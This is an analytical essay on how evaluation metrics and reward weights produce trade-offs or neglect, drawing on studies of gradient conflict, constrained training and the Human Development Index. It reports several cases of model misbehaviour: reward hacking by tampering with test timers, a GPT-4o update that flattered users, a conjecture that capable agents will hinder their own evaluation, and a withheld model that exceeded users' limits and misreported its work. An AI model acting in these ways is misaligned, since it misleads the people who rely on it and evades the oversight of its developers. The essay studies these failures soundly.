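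*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, warns against treating everything called reward hacking as the same problem. A model that tampers with the timer in a coding test is exploiting a fault in the test, but a model may write correct but unreadable code because it was not rewarded for readability. Wang and Huang's proposition concerns the second kind of failure, so cases of tampering are weak evidence for it.

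### Does coverage vanish as an agent gains tools?

Wang and Huang assume that each tool a model can call, such as web search, adds at least one quality to check. They also assume that a fixed share of tool pairs each add another, such as whether the model correctly passes one tool's output to the next. The number of qualities then grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities covered falls towards zero.

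If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluator who checks five qualities per tool covers 91 per cent of them with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100. The arithmetic is correct, but Wang and Huang assume how evaluation budgets grow, and they support that assumption with reasoning about costs rather than data. One test of the finished work might also catch errors in many pairs of tools at once.

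They also claim that distortion must grow as coverage falls, but the main proposition they cite shows only that some distortion exists. The claim fails in their own model if each covered quality keeps the same weight. The table assumes that all qualities have a true weight of 1, that scores follow the same square-root rule as in the office example, and that λ is 0.5.

| Share of qualities covered | Value lost if each covered quality has an evaluation weight of 1 | Value lost if the total evaluation weight stays fixed |
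|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

In the middle column, the loss shrinks because nearly all the qualities end up with the same low index and compete equally. In the last column, the few covered qualities share the weight meant for all the qualities, so the evaluation directs more and more effort to them. An agent with more tools could therefore have a serious problem, but the loss depends on how strongly its developers reward the qualities they can still measure.

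Wang and Huang propose a direct test: give the same model more tools and measure the qualities that its evaluation leaves out. They do not report having run it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, already includes a measure based on their index. It multiplies an estimate of distortion by about 2.7 for five tools and 6.6 for ten, and caps the result at 1. The library's documentation describes this factor as heuristic, so the result should not be treated as a measurement.

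Wang and Huang call their last two claims conjectures. One is that, above some level of capability, an agent will start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate. The other is that more capable agents could then produce worse outcomes for their designers. The second conjecture depends on the first, for which they give only a partial argument.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to avoid sycophancy but did not test for it before releasing the April 2025 update. The company suspects that a new reward based on users' clicks, together with several other changes, weakened the primary reward. It says that clicks can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI says sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

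Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for the model discouraged it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

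Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update the next day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Press reports give a less favourable account of the decision. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred this version in the A/B test and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times, adds that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the version too sycophantic, but managers approved it to prioritise engagement. OpenAI, however, states that its testers did not explicitly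 flag sycophancy. The Decoder also reports that the version OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too.

Training partly covered sycophancy, because the primary reward had been limiting it. The training failure therefore seems closer to a loss of effective weight, as in the experiments with unequal rewards, than to a missing metric. The review before release, however, had no metric for sycophancy. The A/B test could not make up for this, because it also relied on users' approval, which flattery tends to raise. Testing more users in the same way would have measured their approval more precisely, but not whether the model was sycophantic.

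### What the account leaves open

OpenAI's explanation combines two possible causes with different remedies. The primary reward may have had too little influence, in which case giving it more weight could have fixed the problem. Or the clicks may have directly rewarded flattery, in which case OpenAI needed better feedback or a smaller role for clicks. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train otherwise identical versions with and without the new reward and measure how sycophantic each one is. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison or say how much each of the other changes contributed.

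The case is also weak evidence for the two theories. Both assume that qualities compete for a limited resource, but the reward may have favoured less honest answers directly, without flattery taking any effort away from honesty. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the case cannot show what happens when optimisation continues indefinitely.

In May 2025, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including those with personality and deception, as reasons to block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let some users volunteer to try certain versions early.

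OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes OpenAI's finding that the main GPT-5 model did nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o on a fixed test of sycophancy. In preliminary tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones. The comparison was with a later GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn, and because GPT-5 is a different model, the results don't show which change in training or testing helped.

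In May 2025, OpenAI also acknowledged that its research on users' emotional reliance on the chatbot was not yet part of its release process. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published in October, describes an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. It reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted in conversations about distress. The addendum also introduced tests for emotional reliance, which OpenAI had left out of its release tests in April. The published results rely on language models to grade responses against OpenAI's own definition of the desired behaviour.

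## How can one tell a real trade-off from neglect?

When one metric rises and another stays flat, the two may conflict, the stalled one may get too little effort, the work may be badly organised, or the measure may fail to register improvement. Each of these four explanations goes with a different observation.

| Explanation | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|
| Real trade-off | With the same resources, everything that raises the stalled metric lowers another one |
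| Neglect | More weight or effort raises the stalled metric, and the designer prefers the result even after counting the losses elsewhere |
| Slack | A different way of working raises every metric with the same resources |
| Insensitive measure | The number stays flat even for work that independent judges consider better |

Several of these can be true at once, as in the office that put 80 of its 100 hours into speed. Whether it had neglected accuracy depended on its manager's priorities, which nobody can learn by measuring the office. Designers should therefore decide how much of one metric they would give up for a gain in another before they see the results, because afterwards it is easy to present any outcome as the intended one.

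### Checking the measure

The easiest test is to check whether the metric could have shown a gain. Random variation can hide a real improvement. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 30 questions right, its score has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a five-point improvement could easily go unnoticed. Engineers can estimate this variation by scoring the same outputs twice and by repeating the training run.

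A metric can also have a ceiling well below the top of its scale. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, trained language models to write summaries that were both good and short. They used pairs of summaries in which people had picked the better one, and counted the shorter one as more concise. In 60 per cent of the pairs, people had picked the longer summary.

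For each goal, their metric divides the probability the model gives to the winning summary by the total probability it gives to both summaries, then averages the result over all pairs. A pair's two scores add up to 1 if the goals favour different summaries, and can add up to almost 2 if they favour the same one. So if the goals conflict on 60 per cent of pairs, the two averages can add up to at most 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. A model that scores 0.7 on both metrics has reached this limit, although someone looking at a chart might think each score could still rise by 0.3.

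Few metrics have a calculable ceiling like this one. The usual alternative is to score work that experts consider excellent. If that work scores no higher than the model's outputs, the metric cannot measure further progress.

### Reading the training logs

When a model is trained on several rewards, engineers can record each reward's average, its spread among outputs for the same prompt, and its correlation with the advantage. This needs no extra training runs.

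| Average | Spread | Correlation with the advantage | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the minimum | Almost none | Near zero | Nearly every output fails, so training has nothing to reinforce |
| Near the maximum | Almost none | Near zero | The model has mastered the reward, or the metric has hit its ceiling |
| In between | Clear | Near zero | Other rewards outweigh this one |
| In between | Clear | Negative | Training is pushing this reward down |

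The third pattern points to neglect. The fourth is more ambiguous, because it shows only that the model's current outputs tend to do well on one reward or the other, but not both. The model might still learn to write outputs that do well on both. Finding out whether it can takes more training, because the logs show only how training treats a reward.

### Retraining with other weights

The most direct test is to train a model on the stalled metric alone. If the metric does not improve, giving it more weight will not help, and the cause must be the model, the training signal or the measure. If it does, an improvement was possible, though perhaps only by making the other metrics much worse.

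*Improving General Text Embedding Model* (2024) compares joint and separate training for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. A model trained on several kinds of task together did worse than separately trained models on 13 of 16 Chinese tests and 12 of 25 English ones. If joint training made no difference, it would do worse on about half the tests by chance, as it did in English. A Chinese result at least as bad as this one would then occur only about 1 per cent of the time if the tests were independent, which they probably are not.

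To learn how much improving one metric would worsen the others, engineers can train models with a range of weights and plot the results. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) did this in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* for models that translate from English into two languages. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models to plot one curve, combining nine mixes of training data, which worked as weights, with six learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the model).

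For French and Chinese, the best models formed a clear trade-off frontier. For French and Romanian, a frontier appeared on the training data but not on new texts, where a mix of the two languages at a ratio of about 30 to 70 gave the best results for both. A trade-off in the training objective can therefore be absent from the performance users see, so engineers should plot that performance.

Poor tuning can also create a false trade-off. Xin and colleagues found that results varied six to seven times as much across three widely spaced learning rates as across repeated runs with different random seeds. An engineer who tunes the learning rate for one set of weights and reuses it for the others might mistake poor tuning for a conflict between the goals. The range of weights tested matters too, because halving a weight sometimes changes very little, as it did with the length reward in maths training.

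### An example with invented numbers

Suppose engineers train a chatbot on accuracy and clarity, each scored from 0 to 100. They value a point of accuracy as much as a point of clarity, so they give both rewards the same weight. Clarity rises sharply but accuracy stalls, so they run the tests. All the figures are invented.

| Training | Accuracy | Clarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 | 110 |
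| Equal weights | 61 | 80 | 141 |
| Accuracy weighted 2 to 1 | 66 | 79 | 145 |
| Accuracy weighted 4 to 1 | 73 | 75 | 148 |
| Accuracy weighted 8 to 1 | 76 | 66 | 142 |
| Accuracy only | 78 | 52 | 130 |

Experts' answers score 95 for accuracy, and repeated runs differ by about a point, so the measure could have shown an improvement. The model reaches 78 when trained on accuracy alone, so it was capable of more than 61. With a weight of 4 to 1, accuracy rises by 12 points and clarity falls by 5, so by their own priorities the engineers neglected accuracy in the original run.

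In the logs, accuracy scores varied much less than clarity scores within each group of outputs, and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20 with the advantage. This may explain why accuracy lagged behind clarity.

The 4 to 1 run also has a higher unweighted sum than the equal-weights run, which was supposed to maximise that sum. So the engineers had stated the right objective, but training failed to maximise it. If they had valued a point of clarity ten times as much as a point of accuracy, the equal-weights run would have been the best of the six, and its flat accuracy would not have been neglect.

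There is a real trade-off here too. Raising the ratio from 4:1 to 8:1 gains 3 points of accuracy but loses 9 of clarity, so the engineers should stop at about 4:1. Suppose they then repeat the 4:1 run with a better learning rate and score 75 for accuracy and 79 for clarity. Both scores are higher than before, so the earlier run also had room to improve on both metrics at once.

### When two objectives pull a model in different directions

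Some researchers look for conflict between objectives during training. For each objective, they calculate the *gradient*, the direction of change in a language model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) that improves the objective fastest. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When the cosine is negative, a small step along one gradient makes the other objective worse. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call such gradients conflicting in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*.

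Their method, PCGrad, leaves the gradients alone unless they conflict. If they do, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

Here g₁·g₂ is the sum of the products of matching components, and |g₂| is the length of g₂. The method changes g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁, and adds the two results.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Then g₁·g₂ is −4 and the cosine is −0.71. The new g₁ is (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2), and the new g₂ is (−1, 1) + ¼ × (4, 0) = (0, 1). The table shows how fast each objective changes at the start of a step.

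| Update | Direction | First objective | Second objective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient only | (4, 0) | +16 | −4 | +12 |
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | +12 | −2 | +10 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | +8 | +1 | +9 |

With the plain sum, the second objective gets worse because the first gradient is almost three times as long. PCGrad improves both, but the total rises slightly less. Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients do harm when one is also much longer than the other and the objectives curve sharply. A step can then gain less on the dominant objective, and lose more on the other, than the gradients predict. They accept that conflict alone does no harm, since the plain sum is still a sensible way to improve the total.

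In tests on simulated robot-arm tasks, one program trained with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in one set and about 70 per cent of the 50 in another. Programs trained without it learned fewer than half.

### Do such methods beat a weighted sum?

Two studies from 2022 found that simpler training could do as well. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the robot experiments with a standard safeguard against overfitting, better scaling of the rewards and a larger store of past experience. Simply adding up the tasks' losses with equal weights then worked about as well as PCGrad. On the 50 tasks it took roughly 15 hours, while PCGrad took more than a week. The researchers suspect that PCGrad helps partly by evening out differences in the tasks' reward scales, which normalising each reward also does.

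They also prove that PCGrad always amounts to changing the objectives' weights from step to step. In the two-parameter example, 1.25 × g₁ + 3 × g₂ gives the same update as PCGrad, (2, 3).

Xin and colleagues tested whether fixed weights could match the changing weights implied by methods such as PCGrad. In their translation experiments, PCGrad and several similar methods only matched the frontier reached with fixed weights, or did worse. In most runs, the weights these methods implied hardly changed during training. Larger models helped more, improving both languages at once. One with four times as many layers also trained slightly faster than the small model did with one of the conflict-handling methods. The frontier therefore depends on the model and budget, and what looks like an unavoidable trade-off for a small model may disappear in a larger one.

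Neither study settles the question, because Xin and colleagues tested only learning from correct examples, not from rewards, and Kurin and colleagues allow that the plain sum may do worse in settings they did not try. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, a 2025 paper on robot control, may describe such a setting. It reports an average improvement of 9.5 per cent from resolving conflicts between rewards, with larger gains on tasks with more conflict and almost none on a quadcopter task with little conflict.

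### Conflict in language models

*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) argues that adding the gradients of several objectives often damages a language model's core abilities, mainly because the gradients interfere. But measurements suggest that conflict is rare in some kinds of training. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the cosine between gradients for different languages seldom fell below −0.1. PCGrad, which resolves conflicts between gradients, performed about as well as mixing the data because such conflicts were rare.

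Rewards for the same answer could conflict more than texts in different languages do. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to be both helpful and harmless, with three runs per method.

| Update | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| PCGrad | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

The gradients never conflicted in the runs with the plain sum or PCGrad. The two rules are identical in that case, so the small differences between their results are due to chance. ORPG, the new method, also reduces the influence of the longer gradient when the two gradients agree. It improved both scores after the same 100 training steps, so the plain sum had left room to improve both.

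However, Fang and colleagues gave both rewards equal weight throughout. ORPG's update is a weighted sum of the two gradients, with weights that change at each step, so better fixed weights might have produced some of the same gain. In a second experiment, on maths problems, ORPG reached 66.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.0 per cent for the plain sum, but its answers were 6 per cent longer. A combined score for accuracy and brevity was about the same for both methods, so the result looks more like a move along the frontier than an improvement on it.

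The best evidence that handling conflict helps comes from Chen and colleagues' study of summaries, in which most pairs had opposing labels. Their method adapts *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which searches near the average gradient for the direction that most helps the worst-off objective. The adapted version stays close to a weighted sum and limits how far it can favour an objective with a low weight. In two models and across five weights from 0.2 to 0.8, it gave a better combination of quality and conciseness than a weighted sum of the losses.

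Because the comparison covered a range of weights, a single bad choice of weights cannot explain the result. Tuning might still explain it, since the researchers adjusted an extra setting of their method for each family of models. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, their method can only settle at points where the gradient of the weighted sum is zero. It may find a better point of this kind, or find one sooner, but the proof gives no reason to expect outcomes that optimising a weighted sum could never reach.

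On current evidence, projecting gradients adds little when they rarely conflict. When they conflict often, specialised methods may help, but most of the positive results come from the papers that proposed them.

### Why conflict during training does not prove a trade-off

A gradient describes only small steps from where the model is now. Suppose one objective is best when *x* = 0 and another when *x* + *y* = 0. If a model starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = −2, a small step for the first objective lowers *x*, while a small step for the second raises both *x* and *y*. The gradients therefore conflict, with a cosine of −0.71. But both objectives are fully satisfied at *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, and the model can get there by taking small steps based on the unweighted sum of the gradients.

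One can also mistake a real trade-off for neglect. Li, Deng and colleagues found that gradients were most similar early in training, so agreement at the start does not rule out a trade-off later.

At a point on the frontier where neither gradient is zero, the gradients of two objectives must point in exactly opposite directions, because otherwise some small step would improve both. A cosine that stays near −1 after progress has stopped is therefore much better evidence of a trade-off than an occasional −0.1. Even then, a solution that is better for both objectives may exist further away. PCGrad can also get stuck where the gradients are opposite. If g₁ is (4, 0) and g₂ is (−1, 0), it removes both gradients, although following their sum would still raise the total. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because gradients estimated from small batches are noisy and rarely exactly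 opposite.

### Which tests work for a public service?

A public service can check its measure in much the same way. Two reviewers can score the same files without seeing each other's scores, and managers can add some files that experts consider excellent. The Home Office and the inspectors could not agree on the quality of one year's asylum decisions, so a change of a few points would mean little if different people had produced the figures.

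In an office, where there are no advantages to log, managers can calculate how strongly each metric predicts bonuses, promotions and warnings, and record how staff spend their hours. If output predicts promotion and quality does not, quality probably has little effective weight. The survey that asked asylum caseworkers about their seniors' priorities is a rougher version of this test.

Managers can also try prioritising the stalled metric on a small scale. A benefits office could let one team take as long as it needs over each claim for a few months. If quality hardly rises, staff probably lack training or clear guidance, not time. If it does rise, the fall in the team's output shows the size of the trade-off. Managers should assign claims at random so that the team does not get the easy ones. The team may still try harder because it knows it is being watched.

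Varying the weights is much harder, because a government cannot run the same year again with different targets. It can compare places with different rules, as researchers did with English and Scottish hospitals, or introduce a policy in some areas first. Such comparisons usually cover two or three sets of rules, too few to trace a frontier, and the places may differ in other ways. An office that beats similar offices on every metric suggests that the others have slack, unless it has easier cases or more experienced staff.

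A public service has no equivalent of gradients, because nobody can calculate how a small change in everyone's work would affect each metric. A short trial can measure the immediate effect of one change but, like a gradient, it can miss later effects. For example, extra checking may slow an office down this month but save it from repeating the work next year.

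## Which ways of combining metrics protect the ones that lag?

A manager can give a neglected metric more weight, but some balanced outcomes never win under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a designer must choose among three options, each scored from 0 to 10 on two metrics. The geometric mean in the table is the square root of the two scores multiplied together.

| Option | Scores | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score | At least 4 on both? |
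|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 | No |
| B | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| C | 2 and 10 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 | No |

Option A scores 10 and 2 on two metrics, B scores 5 and 5, and C scores 2 and 10. B is on the Pareto frontier because A and C each score lower than B on one metric, but no weighted average ranks B first. If the first metric has a weight of *w* and the second has 1 − *w*, A scores 2 + 8*w*, C scores 10 − 8*w* and B scores 5. The scores of A and C add up to 12, so at least one of them is 6 or more. B ranks first when options are compared by their geometric mean or their lowest score, or when both metrics must be at least 4.

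B loses under a weighted sum because the frontier has a dent in it. The point halfway between A and C scores 6 on both metrics, which is better than B. The example office's frontier was a quarter circle that bulged outwards, so every point on it was best for some set of weights.

Rejecting B, as a weighted sum does, is sometimes reasonable, because an office that could alternate weekly between working like A and like C would average 6 on both metrics. But that average is no use to a claimant who needs a decision that is both quick and right.

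With the geometric mean, the value of a point depends on the current scores. At A, an extra point on the second metric raises the product five times as much as one on the first. Doubling all the scores on one metric does not change the ranking, but adding a constant can. If every score were 10 points higher, B would no longer rank first, because its geometric mean would be 15 and the other two would have 15.5. The metrics also need similar weights, because B wins only if the first metric has between 43 and 57 per cent of the weight.

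Ranking options by their lowest score protects the weaker metric more strictly. An option with 3 on both metrics would rank above A, and raising one of B's scores to 9 would not improve B's ranking. The protection a threshold gives depends entirely on where it is set. All three options pass a threshold of 2, and none passes a threshold of 6.

### The Human Development Index

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index (HDI) from the ordinary mean to the geometric mean. The index combines life expectancy, education and income per person into one score for each country. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, explains that the ordinary mean treated the three component scores as perfect substitutes, so a country could make up for a loss on one with an equal gain on another. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*,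 a post from New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), a member of the index's team defends the change by arguing that people benefit more from an improvement in whatever they have least of.

An equally weighted geometric mean protects the component with the lowest score, because a gain there raises the index more than an equal gain in any other component. Compared with an arithmetic mean, it lowers the value of an extra year of life, measured in income, wherever a country's income score is below its life expectancy score. Ravallion found that the Human Development Index's switch from an arithmetic to a geometric mean lowered this value in all but eight of 169 countries.

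In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, income was so close to the bottom of the index's scale that a year of life expectancy was worth only $0.51 of annual income per person. A policy that raised average income by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year would have improved Zimbabwe's score. In the richest countries, a year of life expectancy was worth about $9,000. The richest country's valuation was over 17,000 times higher than the poorest's, although its income was only 460 times higher. Ravallion adds that different limits for the component scales would have made the valuations less sensitive to the switch, much as adding 10 points changed the winner among the three options.

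NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) raises another criticism, that the geometric mean alone lowers the scores of the least developed countries, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. This objection is weaker, since a rule can be sound even if some countries score lower under it. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* defends the new index and finds that it ranks countries much as the alternatives do. But similar rankings do not resolve Ravallion's objection, which is about what the index counts as progress within a country.

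### Floors and multipliers

A designer who cannot say how much speed a point of accuracy is worth may still know that accuracy must not fall below 60. *Constrained optimisation* uses this kind of knowledge. It maximises one metric, *R*, while keeping another, *M*, at or above a floor, *f*:

maximise *R* subject to *M* ≥ *f*

A training program usually handles the floor by maximising a weighted sum with an adjustable weight, the *multiplier* λ:

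*R* + λ(*M* − *f*)

After each round, it updates the multiplier with a step size of η:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(*f* − *M*))

The multiplier rises while *M* is below the floor and falls towards zero while *M* is above it. With several floors, each has its own multiplier.

Suppose the example office has 100 hours, maximises speed and sets a floor of 60 for accuracy. The step size is 0.01, and in each round staff choose the best split for the current multiplier.

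| Round | Multiplier | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 86 | 51 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 82 | 57 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 81 | 58 |
| Eventually | 0.75 | 80 | 60 |

The manager did not have to guess a weight. The final multiplier also shows that raising the accuracy floor by one more point would reduce speed by about 0.75 points.

However, a multiplier cannot select option B in the opening example. If the designer maximises the first metric with a floor of 4 on the second, and the multiplier is λ, A scores 10 − 2λ, B scores 5 + λ and C scores 2 + 6λ. A is best when λ is below 1 and C is best when it is above 1, so training may switch between them. Choosing A three quarters of the time and C otherwise gives averages of 8 and 4, which meets the floor, but each choice of A still falls below it.

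### From safe training in 2023 to recent results

Researchers applied this method to training from human feedback in 2023. According to Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Moskovitz and colleagues set thresholds for the separate parts of a combined reward, and Dai and colleagues limited harm while maximising helpfulness. Dai and colleagues' method, Safe RLHF, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit (*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, 2025).

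When only the average harm is limited, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training with Safe RLHF. With the paper's own method, which counts harm above the limit but gives no credit for being below it, only a few were unsafe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that limit the whole distribution of harm or require high confidence that the model meets the limit.

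The balance between the metrics still depends on how strict the limit is. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), loosening the limit on harm made a model more helpful and less harmless.

Girgis and colleagues used floors to stop a reward for short answers from dominating training on school maths problems. They maximised brevity and set floors for correctness, format and whole-number answers. The table compares the result with GDPO, which normalises each reward but sets no floors.

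| Model size (parameters) | Floor for correctness | Correct with GDPO | Correct with floors | Tokens with GDPO | Tokens with floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 62.9% | 71.2% | 297 | 293 |
| 3 billion | 90% | 77.0% | 80.2% | 330 | 350 |
| 7 billion | 95% | 76.8% | 88.7% | 127 | 257 |

The largest model gained the most accuracy, but its answers were twice as long as with GDPO. The smallest model gained 8 points without writing longer answers. All three models met their floors on the training problems but missed them on the test problems, so a designer who needs 90 per cent in use should set a higher floor in training. Girgis and colleagues did not try a range of fixed weights on this task, and a lower weight on brevity might have produced some of the same gain.

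Normalising each reward separately also mattered here. When the researchers added the rewards before normalising them, the largest model got only 73.1 per cent right. If the rewards are added first, raising one reward's multiplier changes the spread of the total, which changes the influence of every other reward.

In another experiment, Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan routes for a simulated car. The benchmark's overall score multiplies an average of progress, comfort and similar qualities by several pass-or-fail safety checks, so one failed check reduces a scene's score to zero.

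| Training | Stayed on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 62.5% | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Overall score as the reward | 80.0% | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Floors of 99% on three safety checks | 92.8% | 0.80 | 0.77 |

With equal weights, progress rose while safety fell. Training on the overall score avoided most of that damage but still left the overall score lower than before training. Girgis and colleagues explain that one failed check removes the learning signal from everything the car did well. A rule that works well for choosing between finished options can therefore be a poor reward for training. Setting floors raised the overall score, but the model made less progress and missed the 99 per cent floor for staying on the drivable area.

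Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, reversed the roles of length and correctness. They maximised correct answers while limiting the average length to *B* tokens, and updated the multiplier like this:

new λ = λ + η(average length ÷ *B* − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling

The program subtracts λ times the fraction by which an answer exceeds the token budget, *B*, from the answer's score. Answers within the budget lose nothing, because penalising every token had pushed the model towards extremely short answers. λ can be at most *B* ÷ (maximum length − *B*), which is 1 for a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000. This limit ensures that a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores at least as well as a short wrong one.

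With this budget, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 52 per cent fewer tokens across four maths tests, while average accuracy fell from 51.1 to 50.3 per cent. On AIME, accuracy fell by 4 points, and answers still exceeded the budget, averaging 3,976 tokens. Once the model stays within its budget, the multiplier falls to zero and training rewards only correctness again.

### What floors cost

A floor gives people no reason to improve a metric that has already passed it. In the office, accuracy stays at 60 even if raising it by another point would reduce speed very little. When people know exactly where the floor is, it also encourages the bunching seen in ambulance response times.

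Somebody has to choose each floor, and may first need to know what is achievable. Girgis and colleagues set lower correctness floors for smaller models because a floor that is too high may be impossible to meet. An office with 100 hours cannot score 75 on both metrics, so if both floors were 75, at least one multiplier would keep rising. Because Girgis and colleagues' multipliers always add up to a fixed total, one impossible floor can reduce the weight on the others and stop progress on them too.

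A stricter penalty can also hurt performance on the main task. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven ways to train agents to work within a stated budget of steps, tokens or calls to other programs. One reward was 1 for success within the budget and 0 otherwise. Its success rate was, on average, 3.3 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. Giving −1 for any overspending generally produced the best compliance, but the average gap grew to 6.0 points. The agents may have become too cautious near the limit, since failing within the budget scores higher under this reward than succeeding just over it.

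The smallest gap, 2.9 points, came from combining a multiplier for how often agents overspent with a penalty for how much they overspent. But each setting used only one random seed, so the 0.4-point lead over the simple rule could be due to chance.

The Home Office set its targets for asylum decisions without a multiplier. Managers raised the targets for output even though quality was below its 75 per cent target. Under the update rule, the weight on quality would have kept rising until 75 per cent of decisions were satisfactory.

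### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can also apply a threshold to a finished model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task but was worse at staying within users' limits and reporting what it had done. It could carry on without asking permission and use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

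Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in task completion could have outweighed these faults. OpenAI instead required the model to pass separate tests for safety and alignment. It had no such test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and describing its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The press reports give neither the model's scores nor the required threshold, so outsiders cannot judge how narrowly it failed.

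The reason the model got worse is also unclear. Jain said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, and that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The decline could reflect a real trade-off, or it could reflect neglect, since an agent trained with too little weight on staying within scope would behave the same way. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, so OpenAI seems to think more training can fix at least part of the problem.

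A release threshold can keep a faulty model from the public, but it comes too late to guide the model's training. It also protects only the qualities that the company tests.

### Adding, hiding and randomising metrics

Other remedies change the metrics themselves. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that judging a school half on reading and half on arithmetic gives no weight to science, art or sport. Even a crude metric, such as the hours spent on art, would reduce the pressure to drop art lessons. But staff may not understand a complicated set of metrics well enough to respond to it.

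Employers can also keep a metric secret. Staff cannot game a metric they do not know about, and may instead aim for what they think their employer wants. Choosing the metric after the work is done has a similar effect and lets the employer punish attempts at gaming. Manheim warns that secrecy damages trust and that choosing afterwards leaves room for favouritism or corruption. He thinks public authorities should meet a higher standard of fairness, so both methods suit them poorly.

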